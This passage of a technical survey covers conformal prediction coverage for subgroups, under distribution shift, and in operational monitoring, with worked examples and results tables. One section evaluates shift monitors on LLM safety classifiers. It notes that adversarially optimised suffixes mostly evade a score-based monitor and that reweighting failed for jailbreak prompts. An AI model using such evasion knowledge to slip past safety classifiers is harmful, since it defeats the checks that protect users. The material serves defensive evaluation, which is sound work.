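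| Task | Sets | Largest coverage difference between groups | Largest difference in set size | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Common threshold | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Group-specific | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| | Average-k | 5.8 points | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Common threshold | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Group-specific | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
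| | Average-k | 3.3 points | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voice recordings | Common threshold | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Group-specific | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| | Average-k | 2.8 points | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, group-specific thresholds made coverage more equal but benefits less equal than a common threshold did. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size: equalising coverage requires larger sets for the group that is harder for the model and smaller sets for the easier group, and smaller sets help people more. For photographs of older people, the odds ratio fell from 1.08 with a common threshold to 0.91 with group-specific ones. A ratio below 1 would mean that the sets did harm, but neither figure differs significantly from 1.

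They recommend equalising set size instead of coverage. The experiments support this less strongly than the criticism of equalised coverage, because no participant saw sets designed to have equal sizes. The evidence for it is a correlation across nine combinations of task and method, and the biography task doesn't fit that correlation. In that task, average-k gave women and men sets of almost identical average size, but its benefits were as unequal as those of group-specific thresholds. The ratio of benefits also compares only the most extreme pair of groups, so noise tends to push it above 1, especially with four age categories.

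The common threshold can misinform users, a drawback that the accuracy figures don't measure. In the photograph task, participants read that the sets had 90% coverage, but coverage differed by 11.4 points between age groups, so the statement was wrong for at least one group. Romano and co-authors wanted to prevent this kind of misinformation.

Which standard matters more depends on how the prediction set is used. A delivery robot that steers around a prediction region gets no benefit from a small region that leaves out the pedestrian, so coverage among children should take priority. A doctor who must choose one diagnosis may do worse with a long list than with no list. In that case, the hospital should measure doctors' accuracy in each group with and without the sets, and count missed haemorrhages separately because the experiments treated all wrong answers as equally harmful.

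## Subgroup coverage when the data also change

A separate threshold for a group guarantees coverage only if the group's new members resemble its past ones. The online update of adaptive conformal inference does not require this, but it guarantees coverage only on average over all time steps. Neither method therefore guarantees coverage for a hazardous subgroup whose errors change over time.

Suppose a river is already high on 5% of days, and missed forecasts do the most harm on those days. Over 1,000 days, the forecaster's prediction sets miss the actual level on 25 of the 50 high-water days and 75 of the 950 ordinary days. The 100 misses give a long-run coverage of exactly 90%, because 92.1% coverage on ordinary days is enough to offset only 50% on high-water days. With exponential errors and a common threshold, this happens if errors on high-water days average about 3.7 times those on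 ordinary days.

Now suppose the errors on high-water days double while the online update keeps running. The table assumes a small step size and high-water days scattered through the year.

| Coverage | Ordinary days | High-water days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 92.1% | 50% | 90.0% |
| Just after the change | 92.1% | 29% | 89.0% |
| Once the update has adjusted | 93.1% | 31% | 90.0% |

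Raising the threshold by about 5% is enough for the update to restore the average, and nearly all the extra hits fall on ordinary days. A miss on a high-water day enlarges the next day's set, but that day is usually ordinary. Nine hits reverse the increase from one miss, and high-water days are 20 days apart on average, so the increase has usually been reversed by the time the river rises again. If the high-water days come in one long run, the threshold rises during the run, but too late for its first days.

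### A separate update for the hazardous days

The forecaster knows in the morning whether the river is high, and so can keep a separate working level for high-water days and update it only after those days. The long-run bound then applies to high-water days on their own, no matter how their errors change.

After 50 high-water days, with a step size of 0.05 and a starting level of 0.10, the bound allows a deviation of 0.95/2.5, or 38 percentage points, but as before, this figure applies to overcoverage. Undercoverage can reach at most 0.15/2.5, or 6 points, which is three misses more than the planned five.

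That limit is tight because the method returns useless sets. Three misses in a row lower the working level from 0.10 to −0.035, and the sets for the next eight high-water days contain every possible water level. Those eight days take about 160 calendar days to occur.

A smaller step size avoids such jumps but makes the update very slow for a rare group. In the earlier example, where errors doubled and coverage fell to 68%, a step size of 0.005 needed 125 updates to bring coverage back to 85%. If one day in 20 is a high-water day, that takes almost seven years. A step size of 0.05 shortens the recovery to about 250 days, but coverage then fluctuates with a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points even when nothing changes.

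### Many overlapping groups on any sequence

Updating each group's threshold separately gives conflicting thresholds when a day belongs to several groups, such as high water and snowmelt. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that handles any list of groups, provided the forecaster knows which groups a case belongs to before predicting. Like the online update, it works on any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary.

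1. Divide the range of thresholds into narrow bins. For each combination of group and bin, keep a running total of hits minus the number expected at the target coverage.
2. For a new case, combine the totals of all its groups within each bin, giving extra weight to large errors.
3. Find two neighbouring bins, one where these groups have had too many hits and one where they have had too few. Choose a threshold at random from just below or just above the border between them.

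The method uses the smallest threshold if every bin has had too many hits, and the largest if every bin has had too few.

The two thresholds in step 3 are so close that they nearly always produce the same hit or miss, but the result counts towards a different bin depending on which threshold is used. The method sets their probabilities so that the expected effects on the two bins cancel, whatever the outcome. This prevents large errors from building up in any group. The method requires that scores rarely fall between the two thresholds, which a user can ensure by adding a little random noise to the scores.

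The error for a group within one bin shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds in which the group appeared and the threshold fell in that bin, so halving the error takes about four times as many of these rounds. No method can do much better, because measured coverage over 100 cases has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points even when the prediction sets are perfect. A group that appears on 5% of 10,000 days has 500 cases, or only 100 per bin if its thresholds are spread evenly over five bins.

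The theorem also multiplies this rate by a constant that grows with the number of groups and bins. With 20 groups and 40 bins, a guarantee within 10 percentage points would take hundreds of millions of appearances. Bastani and colleagues believe the large constant comes from their proof rather than the algorithm, and their experiments support this.

In one of those experiments, they predicted the volatility of a stock over about 5,300 trading days. They defined 20 overlapping groups, consisting of every day, every second day, every third day and so on up to every 20th day, and added noise to the returns separately for each group. With the ordinary online update, coverage was very close to 90% overall but fell short in most other groups, by 10 to 20 points in the worst cases. With the new method, coverage stayed close to 90% in all 20 groups, including the smallest, with only 5% of the days.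 Because the noise was artificial, the test shows that the method can correct such differences between groups, but not how large they are in real markets.

Another test presented scores in increasing order. The online update reached its coverage target mostly by issuing sets that contained every possible outcome. The new method can't rely on such sets because it guarantees multivalid coverage. The average set width was 1.84 for the online update and 0.53 for the new method.

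Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) extend the online update to overlapping groups in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*. As in the regression by Jung and colleagues, a case's threshold is the sum of its groups' adjustments. A miss raises all these adjustments, and a hit lowers them slightly. The paper proves that a group's surplus of misses grows no faster than √T over T rounds. Ignoring constants, this allows 100 surplus misses after 10,000 rounds. For a group that makes up 5% of cases, that is 100 out of 500, so its coverage could still be 20 percentage points below the target.

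In their experiments, this method approached the target faster than Bastani and colleagues' method, and the adjustments stayed much smaller than the theory allows. But it does not guarantee multivalid coverage. Within each group, both methods guarantee coverage only in the long run.

### Borrowing from similar cases

A method learns slowly about a rare group because the group produces few outcomes. Outcomes from similar cases may arrive sooner. For example, the latest American trading session is already over when the Tokyo stock market opens. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) uses this kind of information in panel data, which follow many units, such as stocks or households, over time.

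The method sets each target unit's threshold from the other units' latest scores, giving more weight to units whose past inputs were similar on average to the target's. Each target also has its own working level, which the method updates whenever the target's outcome becomes known. If the level gets too low for a finite threshold, the method uses the largest score among the other units as the threshold to avoid an infinite prediction set.

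The table gives average coverage among the worst-covered tenth of target units, for a target coverage of 90%. On the first three panels, the methods received only about a fifth of the target outcomes. The last column compares the full method's intervals with those from a common threshold.

| Panel | Common threshold | Similarity weights only | Own working level only | Both | Width with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
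| Hourly US stock returns | 63.6% | 77.2% | 81.3% | 84.8% | 8% wider |
| Daily retail sales | 57.9% | 69.7% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 4% narrower |
| Household electricity use | 64.6% | 76.3% | 83.6% | 85.8% | 17% wider |
| Tokyo stocks, using US stocks | 72.7% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 6% wider |

The common threshold already gave average coverage slightly above 90% over all units on every panel. The full method removed most of the shortfall among the worst-covered units. The remaining gaps look larger than they are, because the worst tenth was chosen after the test and so includes units whose coverage was low partly by chance. On the Tokyo panel, with 100 rounds, the worst tenth would average about 85% even if every stock had 90% coverage and days were independent. On the other panels, with 500 or 600 rounds, it would average about 88% under the same assumptions, so their remaining gaps are probably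 partly real.

These measurements are better than the theory guarantees. With a fifth of the outcomes revealed over 500 rounds and the step size used in the tests, the theorem allows a unit's average miss rate to exceed 10% by about 12 percentage points. The theorem also assumes that the largest score among the other units is usually large enough to cover the target. Tu and Giesecke prove that one cannot determine from the observed data how well the other units represent the target in the current round.

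Missing outcomes cause a second problem. If only 20% of outcomes are revealed and the sets miss 10% of those, the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 2% to 82%. The guarantee therefore requires outcomes to go missing completely at random. This condition would fail at a clinic whose sickest patients stop coming to follow-up visits, and coverage matters most for those patients.

### Intensive care in unfamiliar hospitals

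Hospitals often deploy a model before they have outcome data from their own patients. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation using GOSSIS, a collection of intensive-care records. The task is to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, using data from the first day in intensive care. Doctors don't take the same measurements for every patient, and which ones are missing varies between hospitals.

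In an ICML 2026 abstract, You, Ou and Shi report that using one threshold for all patients gave 90% coverage overall but only 82% in a group with few missing measurements. This may be because doctors order more tests for sicker patients, whose survival is harder to predict. The abstract does not give the group's size.

The study separates two causes of a group's deviation from target coverage. Let F be the distribution of all calibration scores, F_k the distribution of calibration scores in group k, and H_k the distribution of that group's scores in the new hospitals. Define

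η_k = the largest difference between F_k and F at any score,

δ_k = the largest difference between H_k and F_k at any score.

The first quantity measures how much the group already differed from other patients at calibration. The second measures how much the group itself has changed. Without ties, and with independent calibration cases, a common threshold gives an expected coverage in group k that differs from the target by at most

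η_k + δ_k + 1/(n + 1),

while a separate threshold based on n_k cases gives at most

δ_k + 1/(n_k + 1).

Separate thresholds remove η_k because the group's scores are no longer mixed with other groups' scores, but δ_k remains because all the calibration scores still come from the old hospitals.

In the earlier example of routine and complex patients, complex patients' errors averaged 3 days at calibration, and the common threshold of 2.7 days covered 59.6% of them. If their errors average 4.5 days in a new hospital, coverage under the common threshold falls to 45%. A separate threshold of 6.9 days raises this to 78.5%, still 11.5 points below target. More calibration patients from the old hospital would not close that gap.

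In a longer text from September 2026, You et al. tested separate thresholds on 106,488 patients from 82 hospitals. They used different hospitals for training, calibration and testing, and repeated the split ten times. They used a further set of hospitals to choose the measurement whose missing rate varied most between hospitals. This was urine output in five splits and the highest bicarbonate level in the other five. They then set separate thresholds for patients with and without that measurement.

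The table shows the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90%, in either direction. For the last column, the researchers calculated the deviation in each of the 76 test hospitals and averaged the results.

| Model | Common threshold | Separate thresholds | Change within individual hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 4.0 points | 2.1 points | −0.45 points |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 2.9 points | 2.6 points | +0.23 points |
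| Neural network | 2.9 points | 1.7 points | −0.04 points |

After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the changes within hospitals differs significantly from zero. For logistic regression and the neural network, most of the apparent improvement disappears because opposite errors no longer cancel. In a constructed example, coverage at one hospital is 80% for patients with the measurement and 100% for those without it, and these figures are reversed at a second hospital of the same size. Both groups have exactly 90% coverage when the hospitals are pooled, but not at either hospital alone.

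For gradient-boosted trees, the result changes because pooling gives more weight to hospitals where a group is common. The last column is therefore more relevant than the pooled figures to a hospital deciding whether to use the method.

The choice of measurement may also limit the benefit. A missing rate that varies widely between hospitals does not imply a large η_k, and You and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a heuristic. Grouping patients by predicted risk worked better across a wider list of missing-measurement groups. With gradient-boosted trees, the worst deviation in that list was 2.0 points when grouping by three risk levels and 11.6 points when grouping by missing measurements.

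None of these thresholds targeted coverage among patients who died. With gradient-boosted trees and separate thresholds for missing measurements, overall coverage was 89.5%, but the sets contained "death" for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Calibrating by predicted risk and outcome together raised the 16.1% to 90.8%, but 63.7% of all patients then got a set containing both outcomes.

### Image classes that fail after a shift

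Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, calibrated CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP on ImageNet photographs. These three models match images to written labels without training on labelled examples of the task. Sharma and Dutta then tested the prediction sets on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings for each of the same 1,000 classes.

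With a 90% target and a score based on cumulative probabilities, overall coverage was about 86% for all three models. But 10% to 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst class had 0%. Chance cannot explain so many classes with low coverage. With 50 drawings per class, only about one class in 1,000 would fall below 70% if every class had true coverage of 86%, and about one in 50,000 if true coverage were 90%.

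Sharma and Dutta tested whether measurements on the original photographs could warn of low coverage on the drawings. For each class, they checked coverage, accuracy, the model's confidence and the probability the model gave the true label. These signals had rank correlations of only 0.06 to 0.19 with coverage on the drawings. Accuracy on the drawings had a correlation of about 0.7, but measuring it requires labelled drawings. Sharma and Dutta tested each signal separately, so a combination might still predict some of the coverage failures.

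They also tried several repairs, and the table gives the results for CLIP. Conf-OT is an existing method that uses unlabelled images from the new setting to realign the model's scores.

| Method | Data needed from the drawings | Overall coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | none | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Class thresholds from photographs | none | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
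| Conf-OT | unlabelled drawings | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Class thresholds from drawings | labelled drawings | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Thresholds set separately for each class on photographs failed on the drawings because, as You and colleagues describe, they corrected for differences between classes at calibration but not for changes within each class. These thresholds had a rank correlation of at most 0.20 with those needed for the drawings. Raising the target coverage to 99.9% increased coverage of CLIP's worst class only to 31%, and the average set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels. Larger models were more accurate, but coverage was still below 70% for 10% to 13% of classes.

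Sharma and Dutta say the 75% achieved with labelled drawings is still below target. That is probably too harsh, because with 50 drawings per class, chance alone would put the worst of 1,000 perfectly calibrated classes at about 74%. The share of classes below 70% is better evidence than the worst class's coverage, because it depends much less on one unlucky result.

Setting a separate threshold for each class takes many labels. A 90% target needs at least nine per class, so with five or fewer labelled drawings per class the thresholds were infinite. With 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, coverage of the worst class was about 53%. Much of that shortfall may again be chance, because the threshold is then the largest of only 15 scores, and by the Beta law about one class in 1,000 would have true coverage below 63%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution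 Shift* (2026) derives a lower bound on the number of new labels needed when nothing is known about how the old and new data are related. An operator who needs coverage in every class after an unknown shift therefore has to plan to collect labels in each class, including the rare ones.

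## Checking coverage in operation

Labels from deployment can also show whether the prediction sets still work. The simplest check counts the misses among labelled cases from a hazardous subgroup and tests whether there are too many to blame on chance. Suppose an operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when coverage is exactly 90%, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm when coverage has fallen to p. By the usual normal approximation, the check needs

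n = [(1.645 √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 √(p(1 − p))) / (0.9 − p)]²

independent cases from the subgroup. The last column assumes that one case in a hundred is hazardous.

| Actual coverage, 90% target | Hazardous cases needed | Cases needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 2,000 |
| 80% | 69 | 6,900 |
| 85% | 253 | 25,300 |
| 88% | 1,471 | 147,100 |

With only 20 hazardous cases, the check would miss a drop in coverage to 80% nearly two times out of three, so the absence of an alarm in a small group is weak evidence that coverage has held.

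The number of labels needed to check coverage in a group depends on what defines the group. A hospital can wait for 69 patients from a rare age group and follow up only those. To check coverage for haemorrhages, it may need labels for all 6,900 head scans, because it needs a scan's label to know whether the scan belongs to the group.

### Fixing the groups and the model in advance

Suppose the operator checks 20 separate groups of 69 cases, and true coverage is 90% in all of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, and the lowest measured coverage will average about 83%. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, explain that the lowest of many measured figures is on average below every group's true coverage, because the group that measures lowest by chance differs each time.

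If the operator chooses one group before looking at the data, the ordinary test applies. To test all 20 groups with a 5% risk of any false alarm, the operator can allow each test a risk of 0.25%, but each group then needs 139 cases instead of 69. The operator can also use half of the data to find the group with the worst coverage, then test that group on the other half.

The choice of model also affects measured coverage. In *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) used German employment records to predict who would stay unemployed for more than a year. They built 900 versions of the model by varying the algorithm, the training data, the input variables and their scaling. They calibrated each version on about 87,000 unemployment spells from 2015 and tested it on about 90,000 from 2016, with a coverage target of 90%.

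Median coverage across the versions was 91.2% overall and 91.1% for non-German job seekers, but within that group it was 92.7% for men and 88.6% for women. By the formula above, detecting a gap of 1.4 points takes about 3,000 cases from the group. Coverage for non-German job seekers varied much more between versions than overall coverage. Tree-based models produced smaller sets on average but lower coverage for non-German women, so an analyst who picked the model with the smallest sets could widen this gap without noticing.

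Half of the 900 versions left non-German job seekers out of the training data. Few agencies would do this deliberately, so the full spread across versions probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary choices. Still, a coverage check applies only to the version tested, so a new model needs a new check. An operator who tries many versions and keeps the one with the best subgroup coverage also needs fresh cases to measure that coverage, because picking the best result tends to overstate it (the optimizer's curse).

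### Training a classifier to find the misses

Checks on named groups can't find failures in groups nobody thought of. To look for such failures, Braun and colleagues train a classifier to predict from the inputs whether a prediction set contains the true outcome. If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can beat a constant prediction of 90%. If one beats it on cases outside its training data, coverage must differ from the target for some inputs. They call the improvement the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT).

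The version they recommend estimates the average distance between the target and coverage at each input.

1. Split the labelled cases into five parts. Predict coverage for the cases in each part with a classifier trained on the other four.
2. If the predicted coverage is below 90%, count +0.9 for a miss and −0.1 for a hit.
3. If it is above 90%, count −0.9 for a miss and +0.1 for a hit.
4. Average these numbers over all cases.

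In the earlier hospital example, 80% of patients were routine, with 95% coverage, and 20% were complex, with 70% coverage. A classifier that separates the two groups perfectly gives 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. The first term, from step 2, measures under-coverage, and the second, from step 3, measures over-coverage, so the operator can report them separately. The expected result is lower if the classifier puts some patients on the wrong side of 90%. Apart from sampling noise, the estimate is therefore a lower limit on the true average distance from 90%, and a result near zero may only mean that the classifier was weak.

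Braun and colleagues compared this measure with older ones on simulated data with eight inputs, only the first of which affected how noisy the outcome was. They used 1,500 test cases to apply each measure to ordinary conformal intervals and to ideal intervals with 90% coverage at every combination of input values.

| Measure | Ordinary intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 90%, estimated with ERT | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
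| Average distance from 90% across clusters of similar inputs | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Coverage in the worst cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Coverage in the worst slice | 74.0% | 79.0% |

The true average distances were 9.8 points and zero. The clusters masked nearly all of the problem because they mixed low-noise and high-noise cases. The worst-slice search indicated a serious failure even for the ideal intervals, and still did with 50,000 cases.

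On eight real data sets, a fast tree-based classifier detected on average 69% of the largest deviation that any method found at any sample size, compared with 34% for clustering. If the coverage problem is widespread, an operator can therefore get a useful ERT estimate from one or two thousand labelled cases.

Small hazardous subgroups are harder to find with ERT. With 1,500 cases, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, while a group that makes up 1% of cases and has 60% coverage adds only 0.3 points to the under-coverage part. The classifier would also have just 15 members of that group to learn from. ERT can find unexpected problems, but it can't replace a separate check on a group already known to be at risk.

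### Standard errors when misses come in runs

All these calculations assume independent cases. If forecast errors persist from day to day, a year's coverage can be well below target even though the process hasn't changed. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derive the standard error of measured coverage for a threshold calibrated on n time steps and tested on the next m. For independent errors it is

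√(α(1 − α)) × √(1/n + 1/m).

The 1/n term accounts for random variation in the calibration set. When errors persist over time, σ replaces √(α(1 − α)), where σ² is the sum of the covariances between hits at all time lags. Zhai and colleagues estimate σ² by dividing the calibration period into blocks, measuring coverage in each block, and multiplying the variance of the block coverages by the block length.

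Suppose a river forecaster calibrates 90% prediction intervals on 1,000 days and finds 86% coverage over the next 365. If errors were independent, the standard error would be 1.8 points, so the shortfall would be 2.2 standard errors, enough for an alarm. But suppose coverage in 30-day blocks has a standard deviation of 8 points, instead of the 5.5 expected from independent errors. Then σ is 0.08 × √30 = 0.44, the standard error rises to 2.7 points, and the shortfall is only 1.5 standard errors.

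In simulations of two kinds of series with changing volatility, a 5% test that assumed independence gave false alarms in 16% and 32% of runs, even with more than 500,000 calibration steps. The block method's false-alarm rates were close to 5% for these long series. With 512 steps, its rates were 10.5% and 12.9%, but a correction for the small number of blocks reduced them to 4.8% and 6.2%.

Some series have such long memory that their covariances sum to infinity, so the usual standard error no longer applies. For these series, Zhai and colleagues repeat the calibration and test on many pairs of shorter, neighbouring windows within the calibration period, then rescale the resulting spread to the full length. In their most persistent simulation, even over a million test steps, coverage ranged from 84.3% to 94.0% in the middle 95% of runs.

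They also calibrated intervals for hourly electricity demand in New England on 2024 data and tested them on 2025 data. Coverage was about 91.2%, against a target of 90%. A test that assumed exchangeability rejected the hypothesis that coverage was on target, but the test that allowed for long memory did not.

These methods assume that the series is stationary, so they help to decide whether a shortfall in coverage is evidence of change. A shortfall that isn't evidence of change can still do harm. If persistent errors reduce a flood authority's coverage to 84% for a year, the extra misses occur whatever the test result.

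### Monitors that run continuously

An operator who repeats a 5% test every month on new data has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. A betting process avoids this problem. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that coverage is at least 90%.

For example, the monitor can multiply its wealth by 1.9 after every miss and by 0.9 after every hit. If each case has at most a 10% chance of a miss given the past, the wealth does not grow on average, since 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check it after every case and sound an alarm at 20, and the risk of a false alarm stays within that 5% over the monitor's whole lifetime. If coverage is 80% from the start, the alarm takes roughly 75 cases on average.

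The delay is much longer if the failure follows a good period, because the wealth shrinks while coverage is on target. After 500 cases at 90% coverage, a typical monitor would need about 400 more cases to detect a fall to 80%. Regularly starting new bets shortens this delay but weakens the guarantee. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, kept 50 overlapping bets running and raised the alarm level 50-fold. This guarantees a limit on false alarms over only 50 steps, so for longer streams Leong relies on measured false-alarm rates, which were at most 1%.

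The same idea can test exchangeability, because the conformal p-values of exchangeable data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Leong's monitor multiplies the wealth by 0.3 × p^(−0.7), which also averages 1 for evenly spread p-values. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 7.5, and a p-value of 0.5 roughly halves it. Leong compares each score with one fixed reference set instead of all earlier scores, but acknowledges that the guarantee is unproven for this shortcut.

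An exchangeability test can raise unnecessary alarms about a known covariate shift that the prediction sets already correct for. WATCH, a method that Drew Prinster and co-authors published in 2025, calculates the p-values with likelihood-ratio weights like those in weighted conformal prediction. If the weights describe the shift correctly, the wealth does not grow on average. An alarm is therefore evidence of a change that the weights do not correct, such as a new relation between inputs and outcomes.

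Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed a more direct monitor in 2022. It tracks the average loss of a deployed model and sounds an alarm only on strong evidence that the loss has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. If each miss counts as a loss of 1, the monitor tracks coverage.

| What the monitor tracks | Needs outcomes? | What an alarm indicates | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
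| Exchangeability of scores | yes | The scores have changed, or depend on their order | Whether coverage rose, fell or stayed the same |
| Exchangeability with weights (WATCH) | yes | A change that the weights do not correct | How much coverage changed |
| Miss rate | yes | Coverage has fallen by more than the tolerance | The cause, and coverage in each subgroup |
| Inputs or model outputs | no | The incoming data look different | Whether coverage changed at all |

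The last row has the weakest link to coverage. For the supply-chain models, for example, shift statistics raised alarms whether or not coverage fell. To protect a hazardous subgroup, the operator should monitor the miss rate separately for its cases.

### Shift alarms for safety classifiers

Leong's main experiment used a monitor without labels on four classifiers that classify prompts to a language model as harmful or not. The monitor compares the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with a reference distribution and sounds an alarm if the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold.

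Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from one of five altered collections, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules). The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs, but 106 runs did not count as valid detections because the alarm came before the change or a matching stream without a change also set off an alarm. The other 86.8% were valid. The average delay was 40 prompts with the shorter window and 46 with the longer one. It ranged from 24 to 94 prompts across combinations of classifier and collection.

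These delays are probably optimistic, because the stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation with a steady mixture, harmful prompts had to make up 20% of traffic for the monitor to detect them in at least 80% of streams. The monitor also raised no valid alarm in 38 of 40 runs on 22 prompts with suffixes optimised to fool one of the classifiers. A successful attack gives a harmful prompt a score similar to a harmless one's, so a monitor that uses only the scores has little evidence of the attack.

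False alarms occurred in 2% to 9.5% of streams of 500 harmless prompts, depending on the classifier. At those rates, a service with 100,000 prompts a day would get roughly 4 to 19 false alarms daily. When Leong tested one classifier on harmless traffic that also included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on similar mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

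Leong then tested whether weighted conformal prediction could restore coverage to the 90% target after an alarm. Each figure measured after the change comes from 200 prompts.

| Classifier | Before the change | Paraphrased prompts, old threshold | Paraphrased prompts, reweighted | Jailbreaks, old threshold | Jailbreaks, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 82.5% | 98.5% |
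| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% | 69.0% | 76.5% |

Reweighting hardly helped three of the four classifiers. The model that estimated the weights received hundreds or thousands of numbers per prompt, so it could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly and gave every old prompt the smallest allowed weight. These equal weights had no effect, although they gave a seemingly ideal effective sample size of 300 out of 300. Compressing each prompt to 32 numbers raised coverage on jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure the size of the prediction sets, so the sets may have reached this coverage by often including both labels.

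The test also fits the theory of covariate shift poorly. The calibration set contained only harmless prompts, and Leong labelled every prompt after the change as harmful. The calibration set therefore had no scores for the label "harmful", and the theorem on weighting does not apply if no calibration prompt resembles the new ones. The low coverage shows the risk of calibrating a safety classifier on harmless traffic alone. A better starting point would be a separate threshold for each label, calibrated on examples of both.

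### Empty sets as a warning without labels

An empty prediction set always misses the true label, so the share of empty sets is a lower bound on the miss rate. An operator can calculate this share without labeled data. With a 90% coverage target, 16 or more empty sets among 100 independent cases would be significant evidence at the 5% level that coverage is below the target.

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, took language models that classify network traffic, calibrated them on one data set, and ran them on traffic from another. In all 12 combinations tested, 96% to 100% of the prediction sets were empty, and none contained the true label. Yet the model's first choice was still correct in up to 78% of cases.

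A model that is extremely confident on its calibration data can have high accuracy and zero coverage on new data. Suppose a label's score is one minus its predicted probability, and the true label nearly always gets a probability of at least 98% in calibration, so the threshold is 0.02. If the model predicts a new case correctly but gives the true label a probability of only 90%, that label's score is 0.10 and the prediction set excludes it. Every other label has an even higher score, so the set is empty.

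Coverage can be poor even when few sets are empty, because an overconfident model can produce small sets with the wrong labels, as the supply-chain models did. Methods that always include the most likely label, or that put an interval around a numerical prediction, never produce empty sets. In these cases the operator needs labels to find out how often the sets miss the true value.
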